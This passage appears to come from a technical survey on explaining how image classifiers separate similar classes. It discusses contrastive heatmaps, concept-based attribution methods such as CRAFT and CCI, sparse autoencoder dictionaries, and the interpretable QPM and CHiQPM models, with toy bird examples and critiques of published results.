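CWOX is closely related to the softmax gradient. The logit of a combined class is $\log\sum_s e^{y_s}$, and its gradient is an average of the members' gradients weighted by their relative probabilities. These are the same weights that Wang and Wang use, restricted to one group. With Grad-CAM on logits, the second stage therefore applies their rule within the group, except that Grad-CAM's own ReLU removes negative cells before the subtraction. For the toy photograph, A and B account for more than 95% of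 the probability and form one group, and the map highlights only the wing.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 ImageNet images. Their main score measures how far deleting the highlighted pixels lowers the class's probability relative to its rivals in the group, with a penalty for highlighting too many pixels. For ResNet50 with Grad-CAM, separate maps scored 0.068, maps that compared each class with all the others scored 0.070, and the two-stage maps scored 0.082. Grouping the rivals therefore improved the score far more than comparing each class with all the others. The score favours the two-stage method because it measures the contrast within groups, though this is the contrast of interest for fine-grained classes.

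Participants also matched two heatmaps to two labels, a task where guessing would be right half the time. Among 60 postgraduate students of machine learning, divided between three methods, those who saw separate maps were right 45% of the time and those who saw two-stage maps 83%. First-year students without such training scored 40% and 75%. The study used RISE as its base method, which estimates importance by masking random parts of the picture, so the percentages may differ for Grad-CAM. The task measures whether people can associate a region with a label, which they could do even if the region had no effect on the network. For an ambulance and a police van, the clue was a red cross that only one map highlighted.

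## Which concepts separate two similar classes?

Heatmaps show where a classifier finds its evidence, but not what that evidence is. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a picture of an astronaut on the moon that a ResNet50 labelled "shovel". An ordinary heatmap marked the important regions but didn't explain the mistake. The paper's concept-based method traced the mistake mainly to the concepts of dirt, which is common in pictures of shovels, and ski pants, which people often wear when they clear snow.

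For two similar classes, an explanation in concepts has to identify what the network detects and also how much each concept moves the margin.

### Subtracting one prototype from another

A PCX prototype records how much each concept usually contributes to a class's logit, so subtracting one prototype from another gives a list of candidate differences between the two classes. Dreyer and colleagues compare several pairs of classes this way, using the last convolutional layer of VGG-16.

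| Pair | Shared concept | More typical of the first | More typical of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brambling, robin | Orange-brown colour | Grey-white spotted texture | Brown, white and black patches |
| Hen, rooster | Eye | Brown-grey colour | Red colour |
| Goldfish, House Finch | "Scales" texture | Orange colour | Animal on a branch |
| Lazuli Bunting, Gray-crowned Rosy-Finch | Brown colour | Blue colour | Black-and-white wings with brown |

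The brambling and the robin are the pair with 80% similarity, and the table lists concepts that might make up the other 20%. But Dreyer and colleagues picked only a few of the layer's 512 concepts as illustrations. People named the concepts after looking at example images. A finch has no scales on its body, so the scales concept probably responds to a repeating pattern that fish and feathers share.

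A more serious problem is that the difference between two average relevance vectors need not match what moves the margin. At the last layer, the difference splits into two parts:

$$\bar\nu_a - \bar\nu_b = (w_a - w_b)\odot\bar f_a \;+\; w_b\odot(\bar f_a - \bar f_b)$$

The part with $w_a - w_b$ is the average contribution to the margin on images of $a$. The other part only reflects how much more of each feature the images of $a$ contain than the images of $b$. Suppose birds of toy species A have an average blue-body value of 5, and birds of species B have an average of 4. Blue has a weight of 3 in both classes, so the prototypes differ by 3 points on blue. They differ by 2 points on the wing bar. Subtracting the prototypes therefore ranks blue first, although blue adds nothing to the margin on any photograph.

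Converting the relevances to percentages, as PCX does, distorts the comparison further. With the original toy averages, blue makes up 86% of A's prototype and 92% of B's, so it appears to favour B, but only because B gets fewer points from its other features. The subtraction reasonably describes how typical predictions for two classes differ, but dividing up the margin is a safer way to explain a choice between them.

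### Finding concepts by factorising activations

PCX uses single feature maps as concepts. Single maps often mix unrelated things, so CRAFT instead uses combinations of maps that tend to be active together. It finds these combinations in four steps.

1. Collect the images that the network assigns to a class, including its mistakes, because the aim is to understand the network and not the labels.
2. Cut the images into crops, resize the crops and run them through the network. After pooling, each crop gives one feature vector.
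3. Stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix $F$ and approximate it by a product of two smaller matrices.
4. For each concept found in this way, show the user the crops that contain the most of it.

The third step uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF):

$$\min_{U\ge 0,\; D\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\,\lVert F - U D^\top\rVert^2$$

Each column $d_i$ of $D$ is the direction of one concept, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept in one crop. Because no entry can be negative, concepts can only add to each other, so the directions tend to correspond to parts of objects. To analyse a new image, CRAFT keeps $D$ fixed and finds the non-negative amounts $u$ that best reproduce the image's features.

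For the class "chain saw", the six main concepts seemed to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk. Only the first two are parts of a chain saw. A heatmap could have highlighted the person's legs, but it wouldn't have shown that the same denim pattern recurs across the class.

When a concept makes no sense because a late layer has merged several things, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and repeats the factorisation on them in an earlier layer.

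NMF is one of several ways to build such a dictionary of concepts. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that the common methods solve the same approximation problem under different restrictions. K-means allows each crop only one concept, while principal component analysis (PCA) requires perpendicular directions and allows negative amounts. The paper compares the three methods on ten ImageNet classes, and the table gives the results for the last layer of a ResNet50.

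| Method | Reconstruction error (lower is better) | Share of amounts that are zero | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

Instability measures how much the concepts change when the method extracts them from different subsets of the images. NMF is a sensible compromise, since it reconstructs the features almost as well as PCA and is much more stable. But its relative error of 0.57 is large, and none of the three methods gets below 0.5, so any explanation built on these concepts describes an approximation of the network's features.

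The arbitrary scale of the features also affects the factorisation. Multiplying the blue-body feature by ten makes errors on it count a hundred times as much, so NMF may find different concepts even though the predictions stay the same.

### Dividing the margin among concepts

Contrastive Concept Importance (CCI), the method of Visser and colleagues, uses CRAFT's factorisation but changes what the concepts have to explain. It extracts ten concepts from images of the target class $a$. For a new image with concept amounts $u$, it rebuilds the features and computes the margin over the foil $b$ from the rebuilt version:

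$$\hat f(u) = \sum_i u_i\, d_i, \qquad \hat M_{ab}(u) = y_a(\hat f(u)) - y_b(\hat f(u))$$

It then divides this margin among the concepts with integrated gradients. This attribution method starts from a baseline, moves in a straight line to the actual input, and accumulates each variable's effect along the way. CCI's baseline is zero, which stands for an image with none of the concepts:

$$\mathrm{CCI}_i = u_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial \hat M_{ab}(\alpha u)}{\partial u_i}\, d\alpha$$

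A concept with a positive score supports the target over the foil, and one with a negative score supports the foil over the target. CRAFT ranks concepts with Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output each concept accounts for. These indices are never negative, so they can't show which of the two classes a concept supports.

The integral disappears when everything after the chosen layer is linear, as it is for pooled features followed by a linear layer. The rebuilt margin is then

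$$\hat M_{ab}(u) = \sum_i u_i\, d_i\cdot(w_a - w_b) + (b_a - b_b)$$

Its derivative with respect to $u_i$ is the same at every point on the path, so

$$\mathrm{CCI}_i = u_i\; d_i\cdot(w_a - w_b)$$

Each concept's score is the amount of that concept times the dot product of its direction and the difference between the two classes' weights. The scores add up to the rebuilt margin, apart from the offsets.

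NMF never gives a negative amount of a concept, so the sign of a concept's score depends only on its direction and the two classes. In the linear case, a concept that favours beagles over foxhounds in one image therefore does so in every image that contains it. Visser and colleagues average the scores over many images both with and without their signs, but in this case the two averages can differ only in sign.

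Each score also splits into an effect on the target's logit and an effect on the foil's:

$$P_i = u_i\, d_i\cdot w_a, \qquad Q_i = -\,u_i\, d_i\cdot w_b, \qquad \mathrm{CCI}_i = P_i + Q_i$$

Suppose crops of the toy species A yield two concepts, plain blue plumage with direction (1, 0, 0, 0) and a barred blue wing with direction (1, 1, 0, 0). The usual photograph has features (4, 1, 0.5, 0), and the best fit to it is 3 units of the plumage concept plus 1 unit of the wing concept.

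| Concept | Amount | Effect on A's logit ($P$) | Effect through B's logit ($Q$) | CCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain blue plumage | 3 | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| Barred blue wing | 1 | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **14** | **−12** | **2** |

Ranking concepts by their effect on A's logit puts the plumage first, while CCI puts the wing first and gives the plumage a score of zero. But most of what the wing concept adds to A's logit is also added to B's, because the wing is blue as well as barred. A concept can therefore rank first contrastively even when it consists largely of evidence that the two classes share.

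Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes $P_i$ and $Q_i$ by opposite amounts, so the split between them changes but their sum doesn't. For example, subtracting 3 from every class's blue-body weight turns the plumage's 9 and −9 into 0 and 0. Whether a concept looks like shared evidence or no evidence therefore depends partly on an arbitrary offset in the trained weights. Subtracting the mean weight row from every class's row first would give "shared" the fixed meaning that the concept raises both logits compared with the average class.

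### The beagle and two other hounds

Visser and colleagues tested CCI on ImageNet with a variant of ResNet50. Their main example is the beagle and the English foxhound, which this network confuses relatively often. Concept 9, one of the ten beagle concepts, was important for the beagle's logit but mattered much less in the comparison with the foxhound. Concept 2 had a strongly negative score, so it supported the foxhound, even though the method had found it in pictures of beagles. A reader using an ordinary ranking would have counted it as evidence for the beagle.

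The split shows that the decision is difficult because the evidence common to the beagle and the foxhound partly cancels. When the foil was the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with the beagle less often, more concepts clearly favoured the beagle. Some of them barely affected the ridgeback's logit or lowered it slightly. Visser and colleagues suggest that the network confuses beagles with foxhounds because it has fewer concepts that distinguish them.

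This comparison is sounder than the split on its own. If the final layer is linear and the images are the same, the effects on the beagle's logit are the same for both foils, so every difference comes from the foils' weights. A vector shared by all the classes changes both foils' effects equally, so it can't create such a difference. But two selected pairs don't establish that a lack of distinguishing concepts explains confusion in general.

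### Deleting the top concepts

If CCI ranks the concepts correctly, deleting the highest-ranked ones should change the margin more than deleting others, and in the direction of their sign. Visser and colleagues delete concepts in two ways. One sets a concept's amount to zero and rebuilds the features from the remaining concepts. The other leaves the original features in place and removes only the part that lies along the concept's direction:

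$$f' = f - \frac{f\cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}\, d_i$$

Deletion with rebuilding can't fail in the linear case, because the rebuilt margin and the CCI score come from the same sum. Removing a concept therefore changes the margin by exactly its score. Deleting the concept from the original features is a more independent test, but it can remove too much because NMF directions usually overlap. For example, deleting the barred wing from the toy photograph's original features leaves (1.5, −1.5, 0.5, 0). The margin changes in the right direction, but it falls by 5 points when the concept's score is only 2. The wing bar also gets a negative value, which a real network with ReLU units couldn't produce.

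Visser and colleagues deleted the top two concepts from the original features for 202 pairs of classes. Deleting the concepts ranked highest by CCI moved the margin in the expected direction more than deleting randomly ranked ones. CCI also beat the ordinary importance ranking, especially for concepts that favour the foil. The gain should be largest there, because the ordinary ranking doesn't measure evidence against the target. The researchers are right to advise caution about the size of the scores and to trust mainly their order and sign, because the reconstruction loses so much information.

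### Is it beagle evidence or dog evidence?

Visser and colleagues also checked whether the top concepts are specific to a pair of classes or stand for something broader, such as being a dog. They deleted the two highest-ranked concepts and measured two changes. One was the change in the margin between target and foil. The other was the change in a group margin $M_G$, which compares a whole group of classes $G$, such as all dogs, with the rest of ImageNet. They combined the two changes into a score:

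$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|\Delta M_{ab}|}{|\Delta M_{ab}| + |\Delta M_G|}$$

A specificity of 0.5 means that the deletion changes both margins equally, and a lower score means that it mostly changes the evidence for the group. In the toy example, this happens even though the ranking is correct. Deleting the barred wing by rebuilding lowers A's margin over B by 2 points, but it also removes some blue, which lowers the margin of the two blue birds over C by 4.4 points, so the specificity is only 0.31.

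For each of 12 target classes, Visser and colleagues tried increasingly distant foils in WordNet's hierarchy. When they compared the beagle with the foxhound, specificity was lower for nearby groups, such as dogs and carnivores. They conclude that the top concepts for this pair still represent much of what makes both animals dogs. The contrastive ranking improves on the ordinary one, but it doesn't cleanly isolate the differences between the two hounds.

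Across the 12 targets, specificity rose as the foils became more distant and the groups broader. The rise with distance is less informative than it looks, because almost any beagle concept would probably show it, whether or not CCI ranked it highly. When the foil is another hound, deleting general dog evidence lowers both logits, so the margin between them hardly changes. When the foil is a truck, the same deletion lowers only the beagle's logit, so the margin changes a lot.

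### Differences that the concepts leave out

Ten concepts can't reproduce every detail of a feature vector, and a small detail may be all that separates two species. In the toy example, the rebuilt margin is 2 but the real one is 1.5, because the rebuilt version leaves out the hint of a long tail, which counted half a point in B's favour. Images of A rarely show a long tail, so A's concepts include no direction for it.

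The loss is worse for photographs of the foil, B. A typical photograph of B has the features (4, 0, 1, 0) and scores one point higher for B than for A. Reconstructing it from A's concepts leaves only 4 units of plain blue plumage, so the two classes tie. The method can't explain why the bird is a B, because the reconstruction removes the one feature that decides it.

CCI's definition also works with concepts from the foil's images or from both classes, though Visser and colleagues used only the target's concepts in their experiments. For fine-grained pairs, using both seems the better default, because an explanation based only on the target's concepts may miss the foil's distinctive marks.

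It would also help to report what the concepts miss. If $e$ is the part of the feature vector that the reconstruction leaves out, then the real margin is

$$M_{ab} = \sum_i \mathrm{CCI}_i + e\cdot(w_a - w_b) + (b_a - b_b)$$

In the toy photograph, the term with $e$ is −0.5. A large value would be a sign that the named concepts don't account for the decision. The overall reconstruction error can't replace this check, because even a small error may fall on the feature that separates the classes.

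Visser and colleagues chose integrated gradients partly because Fel, Boutin and colleagues had found it among the methods with the best theoretical faithfulness scores at this layer. That result is about ranking the concepts in a given dictionary, so it doesn't help if the dictionary lacks the concept that matters.

### Comparing an image with its nearest rival

An explanation can also include the foil's distinctive concepts by comparing the input with an image of the foil. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) does this for a VGG-16 fine-tuned to separate teapots from vases. For a given teapot, the method finds the vase photograph whose internal features have the highest cosine similarity to the teapot's. It ranks the concepts in each image by relevance, using one feature map per concept, and drops every concept that appears in both lists. The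 resulting explanation is that the image is a teapot rather than a vase because it contains certain concepts and lacks others.

Unlike the heatmaps and CCI with the target's concepts, this method can identify something that the photograph lacks. But dropping every shared concept is crude. If red appeared on both the hen's and the rooster's lists, the method would discard it, even though it matters more for the rooster. Because the method compares two photographs, the explanation can also include differences in background or viewpoint.

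The experiments counted the concepts in each explanation, on the assumption that people prefer short explanations. The method divided each image's ranked concepts into four bands, each with a quarter of the total relevance, and built a separate explanation from each band.

| Relevance band | Median number of concepts |
|---|---|
| Very strong | 17 |
| Strong | 40 |
| Low | 78 |
| Very low | 100 |

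The paper interprets the trend as evidence that highly relevant concepts are more discriminative. However, some trend of this kind is almost unavoidable, because each band covers a quarter of the relevance and it takes more weak concepts than strong ones to make up that amount. The weaker bands therefore start with longer lists. Even the shortest explanations contain 17 concepts, which is a lot for a person to read, and someone still has to name them.

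The robustness results are mixed. Turning the pictures upside down significantly changed the length of the explanations only in the weakest band, while rotating them by 10 degrees changed it in at least two of the four bands. Adding noise changed it in all four, but the paper's results say the explanations became shorter and its discussion says they became longer. Even a stable length would be weak evidence of robustness, because two explanations with 17 concepts each may share none. The paper acknowledges that it didn't examine which concepts changed and leaves tests of faithfulness to future work.

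### Which concepts are enough to decide?

The methods so far give each concept a score. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) looks for sets of concepts instead. An abductive explanation is a set that keeps the prediction the same when the method erases every other concept. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction. Neither set includes a concept that could be left out.

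If we treat the toy features as concepts, the wing bar is the answer to both questions. A scores 2 and the other classes score 0 when only the wing bar is left, and B beats A by 12.5 to 12 when the wing bar is erased. The blue body appears in neither explanation, and we didn't have to choose B as the foil to exclude it. In a network with a thousand classes, however, erasing a set of concepts may change the prediction to any other class, so a user who wants to know about one rival would have to count only the changes to that rival.

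Canizales and colleagues get a direction for each concept by passing captions about it through CLIP's text encoder and averaging the results. They then learn a linear map from the classifier's features to CLIP's and another back, so that they can erase a concept in CLIP's space and observe how the classifier responds. They compare three ways of erasing concepts, including their own, which makes the features perpendicular to the erased concepts while keeping the features' projections onto the other concepts.

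With 300 concepts there are $2^{300}$ possible sets, far too many to test. The search becomes manageable if restoring an erased concept never changes the original prediction. Canizales and colleagues present experimental evidence for this assumption, but the assumption is doubtful for similar classes. Suppose A's weight for blue were 3.1 instead of 3. With only blue kept, the classifier would then predict A, by 12.4 to 12. Restoring the long tail would change the prediction to B, by 12.5 to 12.4, and then restoring the wing bar would change it back to A.

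The method was tested on ten ImageNet classes of animals and objects and on ten kinds of satellite image, with ResNet18, VGG19 and CLIP as classifiers. A single image often had hundreds of explanations. For pictures of cars that ResNet18 classified correctly, one version of the search found about 1,600 contrastive explanations per image on average. Many explanations recurred across images, and ten or fewer were usually enough to cover every image of a given kind of prediction. Sets of one or two concepts covered more images than larger sets.

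Some explanations expose a reliance on context, such as "harbour" being sufficient for a ship and "forest" for a deer. Others are strange, such as "fairy" and "coal", which were among the most common explanations for images of annual crops, and one explanation for ships that combined boat, wreck and sea with sausage. These could mean that the classifier uses an irrelevant feature or that the map into CLIP's space is inaccurate. Canizales and colleagues raise the second possibility for VGG19, which had the least plausible explanations. They also had to drop one of the erasing methods for that network because reconstruction alone often changed the prediction.

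None of this tests the method on classes as similar as two tern species. A word vocabulary would need terms for the marks that distinguish such birds, and CLIP would have to represent those terms accurately.

### One dictionary for all classes

A word vocabulary has the advantage that every class uses the same concepts. The concepts that CRAFT finds for beagles have no fixed counterparts among those it finds for foxhounds, so they can't be used in a table comparing all the classes. Visser and colleagues suggest using sparse autoencoders to build shared dictionaries in future work.

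A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a feature vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. We can train it on images of all classes at once, without naming any concepts in advance. The CCI formula applies directly. If the dictionary describes the pooled features, the products $d_i\cdot w_c$ form a table with one row per concept and one column per class. To compare two classes on an image, we subtract their columns and multiply each difference by the amount of that concept in the image. In the toy example, a shared dictionary that includes a direction for the long tail would recover the missing half point, bringing the total to the real margin of 1.5.

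Such a dictionary could also supply the class prototypes. *ConceptScope* (2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. It averages each concept's strength over the patches to get one list of strengths per image. Averaging those lists over the images in a class would give a prototype, and every class's prototype would use the same concepts. Because the features come from an intermediate layer, the simple formula wouldn't apply and CCI would need the full integral.

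A class's most frequent concepts can describe it, but they are a poor guide to what separates it from a similar class. Blue plumage, for example, would be near the top of the list for both toy species. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) uses the most frequent concepts to test a new type of sparse autoencoder. It selects the 1, 5, 10 or 50 concepts that are most often active in a class's training images, rebuilds CLIP's features from those alone and checks whether CLIP still recognises the class. This is a good test of whether the concepts capture the class, and the new autoencoder had the best average accuracy over 11 datasets at every setting.

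*ClasSAE* (2026) instead assigns concepts to classes while the autoencoder is training. It learns a table of affinities between concepts and classes, limits how many classes each concept can be linked to, and can predict the class from the result without a separate classifier. This makes the dictionary easier to read, but its faithfulness harder to judge. Because the labels help shape the concepts, a clean separation between two species may come from the autoencoder's training rather than from the classifier it is supposed to explain.

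A larger dictionary won't necessarily contain the right concept either. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tested how well combinations of an autoencoder's units pick out a class in Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. Each added unit removed some images of other classes but could also remove images of the right one. When the units were very sparse, each could cover a different part of the class, so requiring several at once missed many of its images. A wider dictionary supplied more candidate units, but they didn't necessarily combine well. For two similar birds, there might be no single unit for the wing bar. The margin would then be spread over several units, each covering some of the photographs, and a ranking of individual concepts could place all of them below a shared concept.

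## Can a classifier be built so that its classes are comparable by design?

Concept methods describe a trained network only approximately, and they may leave out what separates two species. Another option is to train a classifier whose final step is short enough to read in full. Norrenbrock and colleagues designed QPM, which represents each class as a set of five features from a shared pool of 50, so a reader can compare two species by comparing their lists of features.

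### Five features per class

QPM, short for Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model, takes three stages to build.

1. Train an ordinary network, such as a ResNet50. An extra loss term encourages its features to respond to different places in the picture.
2. Select 50 of the network's 2,048 features and assign five of them to each class.
3. Train the network again with the assignment fixed, so that the features adapt to the classes they now serve.

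In the second stage, a solver makes all the choices together. Let $s_k$ be 1 if the solver selects feature $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_{c,k}$ be 1 if it assigns feature $k$ to class $c$. The solver maximises

$$\sum_{c,k} a_{c,k}\,w_{c,k}\,s_k \;-\; \sum_{k,j} r_{k,j}\,s_k\,s_j \;+\; \sum_k \ell_k\, s_k$$

Here $a_{c,k}$ is the correlation, over the training images, between feature $k$ and a label that is 1 for class $c$ and 0 for every other class. The sum with $a_{c,k}$ therefore rewards giving each class features that are high on its own images. The number $r_{k,j}$ is large when two features correlate with the same classes, so subtracting it discourages redundant choices. The number $\ell_k$ is larger for features that respond at one spot than for features that respond all over the picture. Because the objective multiplies unknowns together, this is a quadratic programme. Its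 constraints are

$$\sum_k s_k = 50, \qquad \sum_k w_{c,k}\,s_k = 5, \qquad \sum_k w_{c,k}\,w_{c',k}\,s_k < 5 \ \text{ for } c \neq c'$$

The pool of features has a fixed size, each class uses exactly five of them, and no two classes use the same five. On average, 20 of the 200 bird species share each feature, so a feature can't easily become a detector for one species.

Solving the full problem exactly would take too long, so Norrenbrock and colleagues relax some constraints and add them back where the solution violates them. This usually takes less than four hours for CUB. Running the solver on the full problem for three days improved the objective by 0.5% but not the classifier's accuracy, so finding the true optimum seems to matter little. Requiring exactly five features per class, rather than five on average, had a larger effect, raising accuracy on CUB from 84.3% to 85.1%.

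### Reading the difference between two classes

If $S_c$ is the set of features for class $c$, the logit is just their sum, $y_c = \sum_{k\in S_c} f_k$. The cosine similarity between two classes is the number of features they share divided by five. In the margin, the shared features cancel:

$$y_a - y_b = \sum_{k \in S_a \setminus S_b} f_k \;-\; \sum_{k \in S_b \setminus S_a} f_k$$

For two classes that share four features, this leaves one feature minus another. Finding that difference requires no attribution method. The similarities also no longer depend on how training divided the weights, because the weights are all 0 or 1 and stay fixed.

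With two features per class, the toy classifier could become A = {blue body, wing bar}, B = {blue body, long tail} and C = {long tail, webbed feet}. The usual photograph, with features (4, 1, 0.5, 0), scores 5 for A and 4.5 for B, and the margin is the wing bar value minus the long tail value. This design is easy to read but crude, because B is now exactly as similar to C as to A, whereas the original weight rows gave similarities of 0.10 and 0.79, respectively.

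In the QPM trained on ImageNet, the Rottweiler and Doberman classes differ only in their head features. The margin between them is the Rottweiler-head feature minus the Doberman-head feature, and the rest of the dog doesn't affect it, so the two are hard to separate when the head is hidden. The model labelled one Doberman whose head was hidden a Rottweiler, although its accuracy on the two breeds was 87%, well above its average.

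A reader can predict from the lists that the model will confuse these dogs, but not which breed it will assign. QPM rescales every feature by subtracting its average over the training images and dividing by its standard deviation. A feature that doesn't respond at all therefore contributes a negative number, which differs from feature to feature. If neither head feature responds, these constants determine the breed, and they don't appear in the lists of five.

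The same arithmetic explains the mix-ups between the Doberman and the black and tan coonhound in pictures that show mainly the head. The coonhound's list contains both head features, a neck feature that also serves pandas or bears, and two of the four features that the Rottweiler and the Doberman share. The Doberman's lead over the coonhound is therefore

$$(\text{other two shared features}) - (\text{Rottweiler head} + \text{neck})$$

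The Doberman's own head feature cancels. However clearly the photograph shows a Doberman's head, this feature can't help the model reject the coonhound.

When a Bronzed Cowbird's red eye isn't visible, the model can mistake the bird for a Shiny Cowbird. But the rule of five also gives the Shiny Cowbird a feature that the Bronzed Cowbird lacks. The margin between the two classes is therefore the red-eye feature minus the Shiny Cowbird's feature, and an explanation that mentions only the red eye leaves out half of the comparison.

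The rule of five is needed partly because QPM has no negative weights. Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge this limitation with a hypothetical example in which every bird species but one has a black beak. The natural description of the exception is "no black beak", but QPM can't express this and might have to assign the black-beak feature to every other species.

### Making similar classes differ by one feature

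Pairs like the two cowbirds are the easiest to explain, but they are rare. In QPM, a CUB species on average shares four of its five features with only 0.13% of the other species. That is about 26 of the 19,900 species pairs, so more than 70% of the species are not in any such pair.

To make these pairs more common, Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *CHiQPM*, add a constraint to the quadratic programme. They compute a similarity matrix from the correlations $a_{c,k}$ of the first network, comparing each class's row with every other. They take the most similar pairs, 100 for the 200 bird species, and require each pair to share all but one feature:

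$$\sum_k w_{c,k}\,w_{c',k}\,s_k = 4$$

Once the solver finds an initial solution, they keep the 50 selected features but let it exchange some pairs for others that fit better, as long as the total doesn't fall. They skip this step for ImageNet because 1,000 classes using 50 features produce enough close pairs without it.

The similarity matrix has thus become part of the design. Two sparrows may share four features in CHiQPM because the first network gave them similar correlations and the solver then forced them to share features. This partly accounts for CHiQPM's higher Structural Grounding score, 75.0 against QPM's 47.9, although the forced pairs came from the first network, not from human descriptions.

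Accuracy began to fall slightly when Norrenbrock and colleagues forced more than 100 pairs of species to share features, probably because some of the added pairs didn't have four visible traits in common. For those pairs, the shared features have to respond to whatever the two species do have in common, if anything.

### What the restriction costs

The table gives accuracy in per cent with a ResNet50. For CUB, the researchers cropped the images to the bird.

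| Model | CUB | Stanford Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet50 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 76.1 |
| QPM, five features per class | 85.1 | 91.8 | 74.2 |
| QPM, ten features per class | 85.7 | 92.1 | 74.5 |
| CHiQPM, five features per class | 85.3 | 91.9 | 75.3 |

The accuracy loss is small for such a severe restriction. Without cropping, QPM scored 82.9% on CUB and the plain network scored 84.2%, about the same gap as with cropping. Using ten features per class recovers all of the loss on cars and part of it on the other datasets, but doubles the length of each class's feature list.

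CHiQPM's largest gain over QPM is on ImageNet, where it doesn't force any pairs, so that gain must come from other changes, such as longer retraining, a new loss term and a ReLU applied to the features. The ReLU also makes the lists easier to interpret. An absent feature now counts as zero for every class, so two classes tie if only their four shared features respond, with no hidden constant added to either score.

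### Predicting several species at once

CHiQPM can return several species instead of one, which is reasonable when a photograph doesn't show the mark that distinguishes them. For each image, it sorts every class's features from strongest to weakest. At level $n$, it groups the predicted species with every species that has the same $n$ strongest features in the same order. Lower levels give larger groups, and the levels form a tree that the user can follow from general traits to specific ones.

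Norrenbrock and colleagues show this with a smaller model that has three features per class. In a difficult photograph of a Bronzed Cowbird, the eye is pale and the red-eye feature barely responds. The two strongest features narrow the prediction to five species of black bird, including the correct one, and the model returns all five because it has too little evidence to choose among them.

With five features per class on CUB, the levels behave as follows.

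| Strongest features in common | Right species in the group (%) | Average group size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5 | 20.2 |
| 2 | 93.8 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 91.6 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 89.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 85.3 | 1.0 |

Sorting the features separately for each image is important, because with one fixed order per class, even the largest groups contained the right species only 89.7% of the time. Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest that a fixed order puts distinctive features such as the red eye too early, which excludes similar species before the model has detected the eye.

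These figures also give a rough idea of how many mistakes the class lists account for. CHiQPM mislabels 14.7% of the photographs. In 4.2% of the photographs, the right species shares the four strongest features with the predicted one, so at least 29% of the mistakes are between species that differ by one feature, as in the examples. The true share may be higher, because the differing feature is sometimes among the four strongest. In 24% of the mistakes, however, the right species and the predicted one have different strongest features.

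Instead of a fixed level, a user may want a guarantee that the groups contain the right class at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Conformal prediction, a general technique, uses a set of labelled images to choose how large the groups must be to meet that rate. The guarantee holds on average for new images of the same kind, not for each species separately. CHiQPM applies the technique to its tree, and the table compares its average group size on CUB with those of two standard methods.

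| Target rate | CHiQPM | Probability threshold (THR) | APS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 1.22 | 1.16 | 6.30 |
| 90% | 1.73 | 1.32 | 7.20 |
| 92.5% | 2.94 | 1.67 | 8.54 |
| 95% | 9.05 | 2.41 | 11.3 |

Norrenbrock and colleagues call CHiQPM's efficiency competitive, which is fair at 88% but not at 95%, where its groups are almost four times as large as THR's. The previous table shows that two features in common reach only 93.8%, so the model has to return to the first level, where the groups are large, to meet a 95% target. APS, which aims to treat easy and difficult images more evenly, needs larger groups at all four targets. In exchange for larger groups, CHiQPM returns species that resemble one another more closely in the human descriptions. The experiments don't include people, so it is unknown whether bird experts would prefer nine related species to two or three less related ones.

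### Does the "red eye" feature detect red eyes?

The explanation of QPM's last step is exact, because the model adds up five numbers and the one that differs between two classes determines which of them it picks. But the features come from a deep network, and nothing in the design makes a feature stand for something people can name. People choose names such as "red eye" after looking at where a feature responds.

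Training puts particular pressure on these distinguishing features. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for feature $k$ on an image of class $t$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f_k} = \sum_{c\,:\,k\in S_c} p_c \;-\; [\,k\in S_t\,]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the class uses the feature and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network gives the right species 70% and a rival 29.99%. For a feature that only these two species use, the gradient is −0.0001, because raising it helps both equally. For a feature that only the right species uses, it is −0.3, which is 3,000 times as strong. Norrenbrock and colleagues report a ratio of about 4,000 for an example with typical feature values from CUB.

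Training therefore pushes the "red eye" feature to respond to anything that helps recognise a Bronzed Cowbird, not only to its eye. CHiQPM makes this problem more common by increasing the number of pairs that differ in one feature. Its new loss term is meant to counteract the problem by rewarding all five features of the right class equally and penalising the other 45.

The researchers checked the result by measuring how much a feature's value rises when people have marked an attribute in the photograph. They took the best-matching attribute for each feature and divided the rise by the feature's average value. The score was 1.9 for QPM, 3.0 for CHiQPM without the new loss and 3.8 with it, and adding the loss did not reduce accuracy. The features now match human descriptions more closely, but a feature can match one attribute well and still respond to other things.

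Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that QPM's features, like those of most deep networks, respond to several unrelated things. They suggest that a feature may still have a single meaning among similar classes. For example, the red-eye feature might respond to a red eye in cowbirds and to something else in distant species. This would hardly affect classification, because a distant species lacks the cowbird's other four features.

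The evidence comes from one feature in one model. When only the two cowbirds were compared, the feature's value was higher in photographs that people had marked as showing a red eye, by almost four times its average. Across all species, the feature was much less sensitive to red eyes.

The comparison between the cowbirds is weaker than it looks, because the attribute nearly coincides with the species. Any feature that is high for Bronzed Cowbirds and low for Shiny Cowbirds would pass, even if it responded to the shape of the neck. Comparing Bronzed Cowbirds whose eye is visible with Bronzed Cowbirds whose eye is hidden would be more informative. The test photographs in which the model fails without the eye are some evidence that the feature responds to the eye, but there are only a few of them.

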